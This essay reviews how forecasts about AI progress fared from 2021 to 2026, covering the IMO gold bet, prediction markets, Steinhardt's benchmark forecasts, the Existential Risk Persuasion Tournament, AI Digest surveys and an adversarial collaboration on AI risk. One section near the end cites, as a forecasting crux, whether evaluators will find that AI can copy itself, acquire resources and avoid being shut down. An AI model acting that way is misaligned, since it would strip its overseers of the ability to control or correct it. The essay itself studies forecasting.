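In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and a separate geometry program solved problem 4 (Epoch AI, 2025). People had translated the problems into the formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, so a gold-medal score would still not have met Christiano's conditions.

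Almost no contestants solved problem 6, yet AlphaProof's proof of it was a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where contestants usually have to find some hidden structure. Christiano's forecast normally treated problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024. Without that exception, only the time limit would have kept AlphaProof from doing what he had given a 4% chance.

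Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question, links a 20-point rise in its price to an early article, later retracted, and a 30-point rise to the announcement.

| Date | Price of a yes |
|---|---|
| February 2022, after one trader bet it down from 58% | 40% |
| July 2024, after the silver-level result | about 69% |
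| Early 2025 | 82–85% |
| Shortly before the 2025 contest | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% |

The market's forecast got worse as the deadline approached, with the price almost halving in the months before the event happened. Traders had reasons for doubt. In spring 2025 the leading language models scored under 5% on the US national Olympiad, and Google had published little about AlphaProof since the silver-medal result. Manifold traders also cited combinatorics problems and the four-and-a-half-hour time limit as obstacles.

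### Five of six problems

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to a statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, reproduced in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked each proof for OpenAI and had to agree on the mark.

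Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once, had solved the same five problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. It kept to the same time limit and also wrote its solutions in ordinary language, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its work. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* calls both medals unofficial.

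The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes in format can turn a team that might miss bronze into one that reliably wins gold. For example, a team leader might let six students work together, submit only their best answer, or withdraw quietly if they all fail. Tao declined to comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

Christiano had foreseen much of this. Before the contest, he posted rules on Manifold that allowed a system to write many candidate proofs if it chose one itself, but didn't allow a company to run a hundred systems and report only the best result. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If an attempt came within a week of the contest, he would assume that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs that someone had. A commenter under his original post reported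 that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

### Why other markets settled differently

Christiano and Yudkowsky had never quite agreed on what event they were forecasting. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. The difference worried traders because solutions appear online within a day or so and could end up in the training data of a model trained that autumn. Under the market's terms, it would resolve yes if either man said the event had happened. Manifold traders also argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 paper, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky expected the two of them to work out how the debate had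 settled. Both companies announced their results within a week, so nobody had to decide the harder cases.

Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version of the market, in which traders could win cash, but voided it on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest. Its N/A result is therefore not a ruling on whether the gold counted. When a trader asked why the sweepstakes version had closed, the reply on Manifold was that its criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes and that the company had created it in haste. The play-money market stayed open and resolved normally, as did the mathematics entry in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which covered several school contests.

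Wording mattered most where real money was involved. Struct, a site that displays trading data, lists a market with $1 million in volume on whether any AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Its rules relied on the IMO Grand Challenge, which required an open-source system, and on a separate prize for AI mathematics. In the last trades listed, a yes cost 0.1 cents on the dollar, so traders were almost certain that the July results would not count. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has a similar restriction in its title.

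| Question | What would count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, play money | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | Yes |
| Manifold, sweepstakes | The same | Void before the contest |
| Dollar market shown by Struct | The Grand Challenge or the prize shows an AI has won | Yes priced at 0.1% |
| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins | The closed July models could not qualify |

Someone who predicted the mathematical results perfectly could therefore have made money in one market and lost nearly everything in another. The bettor who took even odds against Vassar copied the Metaculus terms but removed the open-source condition, and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to judge disputes.

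### How much the medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the golds depended mostly on which problems came up. It uses a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on which easy problems score about 5 and the hardest score 50.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty | Both models solved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
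| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AI had already solved harder problems than the five the new models solved at the 2025 Olympiad. AlphaProof solved problem 6 from 2024, rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 Google reported that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US contest. The 2025 Olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had surpassed either result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older public model, had also solved problem 3 from 2025 when testers gave it four attempts and let it choose each answer from 32 drafts. Epoch AI concluded that the real advance was in reliability, since the new models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

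The argument is sound on the difficulty of the problems but slightly overstated. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, and no public model had solved problem 1, the easiest on the exam by that measure. A person needs one geometric insight that reduces the problem to a tiny case. The experimental models lacked that spatial intuition and reached the same point through paragraphs of algebra.

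The writer had also published forecasts before the contest, including a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold and a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems and so win bronze or silver. The writer gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Two language models then solved problem 3. It was unusually easy for its position, which explains much of the error, but the result still surprised the writer, who had studied these systems closely.

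### Smooth or sudden?

Christiano had said beforehand that the question would reveal little about whether AI progress is smooth. Few companies had invested in theorem-proving, so even on his view a burst of effort could produce a jump there, and he had almost no earlier results to extrapolate from. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 points. Perhaps he thought a gold would weaken his general confidence in forecasts based on steady scaling.

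The results leading up to the gold don't settle the matter either, because progress looks gradual by one measure and abrupt by another. The best score by any AI system rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Language models writing ordinary proofs went from under 5% on the US contest in the spring to five full solutions on the international one in July. A threshold can also make steady progress look like a jump. A model with an independent 60% chance of solving each of five problems solves all five about 8% of the time, while a model with a 90% chance on each does so 59% of the time.

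Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano could expect to recognise, more than four years ahead, that AI might succeed at the Olympiad within four years. The result did answer that question. Christiano gave it an 8% chance about three and a half years before it happened, so in this case he could not.

Christiano said his first estimates were wrong because he had overrated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, having taken part in the 2008 Olympiad. Yudkowsky had also picked the claim he most disagreed with of all those they discussed, so the error was likely to be larger than usual. Christiano added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought the most likely route was a specialised theorem prover in an easy year, which turned out to be wrong. He had also doubted that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems,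 and in July 2025 no AI found even the correct final answer to problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

The gold also did not settle the dispute between people who trust compute and people who expect new ideas. In the discussion of the $500 bet, the bettor had argued that a failure would point to a missing search method, while another commenter thought it would show that models had to be bigger. OpenAI's Wei credited the success both to new techniques in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and to giving the model far more compute while it worked on each problem. Both sides could cite the result as support, and nobody outside the company could tell how much the new techniques and the extra compute had each contributed.

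## 2021 to 2025: what scored tournaments show about calibration

Calibration is hard to judge from a single question, so between 2021 and 2025 several research groups asked dozens or hundreds of people to forecast the same questions about AI and counted every answer. Most of the questions had fixed scoring dates, which avoids early-settlement bias.

### Steinhardt's benchmark questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned an early set of forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of recognising pictures that someone had altered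 slightly to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. On MATH, they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

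Steinhardt concluded that AI had progressed much faster than the forecasters expected, but he did not think researchers would have done better. He had found the MATH forecasts surprisingly high when he first saw them, even though he thought he expected faster progress than most people in machine learning. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast, which worried him because he regarded resistance to such alterations as a safety property.

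The forecasts may have suffered because prizes averaged about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even with better software.

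The timing of the MATH result is a better reason for caution. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question resolved, and the previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. Records on a new benchmark can jump sharply, so the score on any single date is partly luck. One reader suggested that forecasters should have studied how quickly scores rose on older benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have justified a much wider distribution for MATH.

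In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, though Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two published techniques should already give 74.2%.

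He also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. The rules helped keep his forecast close, because they excluded a method that would have added about ten points but whose developers had trained on disallowed data. Another forecaster skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months, which shows that people with the best information about AI sometimes cannot forecast it in public.

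Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about level at the top, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. Sarma and colleagues cite this work as evidence about which kinds of forecaster are best calibrated, but the evidence is thin. The 2023 comparison covers only two questions, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and the tournament groups made no forecasts for 2023. He judged their 2024 forecasts against what Metaculus then expected for 2024, so the ranking used one competitor's forecasts to score others.

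### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants registered forecasts, argued with people who disagreed and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that made other people more accurate. The arguments did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. For numerical questions, each person gave five points on a distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

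The superforecasters' first-stage forecasts on MATH were too low. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. They raised their forecasts later, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The experts may have done better at first only because they had already heard about Minerva.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes.

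| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so these figures presumably give the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. Both groups' figures were well below that.

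Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters made up the ground they lost on AI partly through better forecasts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Superforecasters' low numbers for AI may therefore reflect a general habit of expecting little change, which usually improves accuracy.

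Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical participant. They performed well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Their success is little evidence that the no-change rule works for AI benchmarks, where it would have predicted a MATH score of about 7% in June 2022. The participants did clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

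Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, but the median did not outperform trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it outperformed the no-change rule. The median improves accuracy when individual errors cancel out. If a benchmark score turns out to be 60 and five people predicted 40, 50, 60, 75 and 80, they miss by 13 points on average, but their median is exactly right. If all five predictions had been 30 points lower, the median would miss by 30, about the same as the average individual error of 29. The median can't remove an error that forecasters share, and in 2022 most of them believed that language models would improve more slowly than they did.

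### Four results that are fewer than four tests

If the four AI outcomes are independent, the averages of 24.6% and 9.7% suggest poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less only about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or less about once in a thousand.

But the outcomes are not independent. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and a language model also won the Olympiad gold. At the opposite extreme, if one underlying surprise determined all four outcomes, the questions would amount to a single test. A calibrated superforecaster would then have a figure this low about one time in ten, and a calibrated expert about one time in four, so neither figure supports much of a conclusion about calibration.

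The truth lies between these cases. If every pair of *n* forecasting errors has the same correlation ρ, the average of those errors is as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent errors. With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 independent errors. Adding more benchmarks from the same period helps little, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. Forecasts made in different years about different advances would add more.

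Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasting errors. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on five later benchmarks in mathematics, coding and computer use correlate strongly with one another, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. Correlated scores don't prove the errors were equally correlated, since forecasters could have anticipated the progress common to all the benchmarks. But if they misjudged how fast general capability would grow, their errors would have been correlated too.

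The Olympiad result also introduces early-settlement bias into an otherwise well-designed tournament. The organisers asked participants for the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved in 2025 only because AI had won. Leaving it out raises the experts' average to 30.0% and the superforecasters' to 12.2%, so the question accounts for only a small part of the gap.

### Forecasting 2025

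In a later survey by the AI Digest, a publication on AI, readers and social media followers predicted AI's progress by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were self-selected, and 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They probably expected faster progress than almost any other group whose forecasts researchers have scored.

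| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
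| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but much too low on Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest a dangerous model. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some had reasoned that developers were optimising their models for the test and that scores usually climb quickly once they begin to rise.

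The combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a record of 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast well below the final result, while those who answered afterwards were slightly too high. Some respondents to the RE-Bench question predicted scores above the theoretical maximum, which suggests that they had not looked closely at the test.

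A minority of respondents also gave 80% credible intervals. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is limited evidence of calibration, because it rests on only five related outcomes. If the best RE-Bench score had been 0.7, for example, most of the 149 people who gave an interval for it would probably have missed. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

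The most striking error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's baseline figure was out of date because the OpenAI portion came from August 2024. The companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error arose because the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating two- or threefold growth.

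The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts was 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast was too low because respondents concentrated on whether a model could help an expert invent a new threat, while OpenAI's rules also counted a model that gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

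In the survey discussed in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be chance. If both groups predicted the scores equally well, the scores can't favour the earlier date. This undercuts the paper's suggestion that the world is naively on track for human-level AI in 2030 because forecasters with that median were about right on benchmarks.

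People with early timelines tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, so expectations about benchmarks were part of the disagreement, though probably not the largest part. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how much progress towards human-level AI a high benchmark score represents, which a benchmark tournament cannot resolve.

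### The forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest ran its survey again and closed it on 25 January 2026, but the forecasts run to the end of the year, so nobody can score them fully yet. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has scored a separate set of her own forecasts. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written in August, she judged that AI had done or probably done three of the easier tasks. These were finishing a Pokémon game, producing a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had arguably written a publishable mathematics paper, but she was unsure because it still explained its results poorly. She judged that it was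 still very far from planning a wedding for 100 guests, another of the harder tasks.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of finished tasks does not by itself support this. If each task had the same chance of being finished on any day of the year, her January probabilities imply that between three and four of the ten should have been finished by mid-August, and three or four were. She may still be right, because AI improves during the year, so most of the successes should come late. She was also judging how close the unfinished tasks were, which the count leaves out.

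The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel has no overall accuracy score yet, but two of its short-range forecasts already look inaccurate. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the first, which concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

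This result is weaker than beating a forecast by five years suggests. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about 16% of the time. The question resolves on the best score, so a lucky run by any leading model counts. The experts needed to allow for luck as well as progress, and most seem not to have.

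The second forecast concerned a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the measure is the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted what this length would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting point of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was only about 20 minutes below the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

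Here the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts' median forecast was 2030. Their average forecast of AI's effect on society in 2040 also rose more over nine months, by 0.39 points compared with 0.20 for the experts, on a ten-point scale of technological importance where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9.

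The panel's longer forecasts are harder to score. The organisers asked for the probability that a majority of panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%, with 2050 as the likely year if it happens. The question resolves on the panel's opinion, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP* after a critic found that its account of an earlier question had blurred this distinction.

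### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasters usually underestimated benchmark results, though by less in the survey for 2025 than in the forecasts from 2021 and 2022. The forecasters in the survey for 2025 had more data on past trends and were predicting only a year ahead. They were also enthusiasts, so their better results do not prove that forecasters in general have improved.

Part of the bias probably comes from how organisers choose questions. They want benchmarks that current models fail, since easy ones are dull to forecast. A score of 2% or 7% can rise much further than it can fall, so any large surprise will be upward. When the starting score is high, as with SWE-bench Verified after o3, forecasters can overestimate progress. Scores may also fall short of forecasts on benchmarks outside developers' main interests, as they did on the altered pictures in Steinhardt's set.

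There are fewer questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and forecasters erred in both directions on them. They guessed about half the actual revenue, and most wrongly thought OpenAI would not raise its rating for weapons risk. But they guessed more than three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions, which would explain the large errors.

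AI revenue grew faster than even people with early timelines expected. This counts against the common view that AI models become impressive as quickly as those people predict, but useful only as quickly as people with late timelines predict. However, that revenue, $30 billion a year, is about 0.03% of the world economy, and what customers pay for AI is only loosely related to how much work it replaces. Similarly, a model can match experts on RE-Bench without being able to automate their jobs, because the benchmark's tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike most AI research.

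Good calibration on other subjects doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened across the 12 domains, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. A superforecaster's record in geopolitics is therefore a reason to listen to them on AI, but their calibration on AI has to be measured on AI questions.

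Small errors in near-term forecasts can greatly change an estimate of a distant date. The Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' predictions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's biological anchors model. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected the price of computing to fall more slowly after 2025 and spending on training to grow more slowly. The actual price of computing was soon outside their 90% interval, and Cotra's forecast of it was certain to be closer.

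Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament gives little help in choosing between people's views of the distant future. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

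## 2022 to 2025: forecasters who disagreed, made to argue

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Of the risks they forecast, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

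Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that comments on a forecast usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time the reasoning behind it had faded from memory. Another thought that strong team identities made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts whom the superforecasters might have persuaded had left.

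The answer format may also have affected the forecasters' estimates of tiny probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. This is a reason not to take either group's exact figures too seriously, though it can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, who answered in the same format.

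### Trying to use accuracy as a tie-breaker

The experts and superforecasters could not persuade each other, and their record on the tournament's 38 settled questions gives an outsider no reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of long-term risk to the superforecasters' lower ones, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

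A weak relationship could still exist, because a score on 38 questions depends partly on luck. Suppose forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.4 with beliefs about risk but accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and beliefs would then be 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13, which researchers could easily miss in a sample of 169 people. Skill at predicting hydrogen prices two years ahead may also have little to do with skill at predicting the next eighty years.

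Some of the questions could not be scored for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and called success at this "intersubjective accuracy". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well probably understand their opponents' arguments best, which would favour the low estimates.

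But people often assume that others think as they do. A participant who put the risk at 32%, far from the typical answer, would have guessed others' answers badly by assuming this, while someone near the middle would have guessed well without understanding anyone's argument. A reader of the institute's announcement also noticed that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had all done well in another forecasting contest, gave higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they agreed with the higher estimates.

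### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Each participant had a call with a member of the other group every two weeks, and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

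The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
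| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The discussions contributed little even to the small changes in the first two rows. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

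At the end, both groups listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists were very similar, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. For example, both said that a sceptic would stress how many things must go wrong for humanity to die out and how hard it is to kill everyone. The researchers had, however, recruited sceptics who gave AI extinction less than a 1% chance and concerned people whom they expected to give an AI catastrophe more than 10%. People with estimates in between might have been easier to persuade.

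Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### Questions that might change a mind

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, each person estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what chance of catastrophe the person should expect if the event did not happen.

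The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair of forecasters, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned one they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
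| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

By her own probabilities, Yael expects the answer to leave her estimate unchanged on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9. This is true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to be more worried in 2030 should already be more worried. The expected gap narrows only because Blake thinks testers are less likely to reach the conclusion. At the researchers' compromise probability of about 22%, Yael's average estimate falls to 21.9% and Blake's hardly changes, so the gap of 22.7 points shrinks by about one point, or 5%. If testers reach the conclusion, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake only slightly. The crux is useful mainly because years without such a finding would reassure the concerned group.

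There was little reason to expect much more from a single question, because a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The two groups might still converge by 2030 if several events surprised them, but the researchers did not ask how people would respond to combinations of events.

Some popular topics mattered very little. Whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group, partly because 4% growth has happened before without AI. Neither group consistently expected more capable AI. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, while the concerned group expected more progress in robotics and in AI that writes better AI. The two groups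 were close on coding.

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose to 5%. The concerned group would cut its estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not change their estimates at all, so the answer is likely to widen the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than merely conform, but they could not separate the two explanations.

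### What the collaboration found about timelines

The gap between 20% and 0.12% was about the risk of catastrophe, not about when AGI will arrive. On the question closest to AGI timing, the groups gave almost the same answer, that AI would very probably surpass people in most cognitive work by 2100. They could still have disagreed about timing, since someone expecting such AI in 2035 and someone expecting it in 2070 could both answer 90%.

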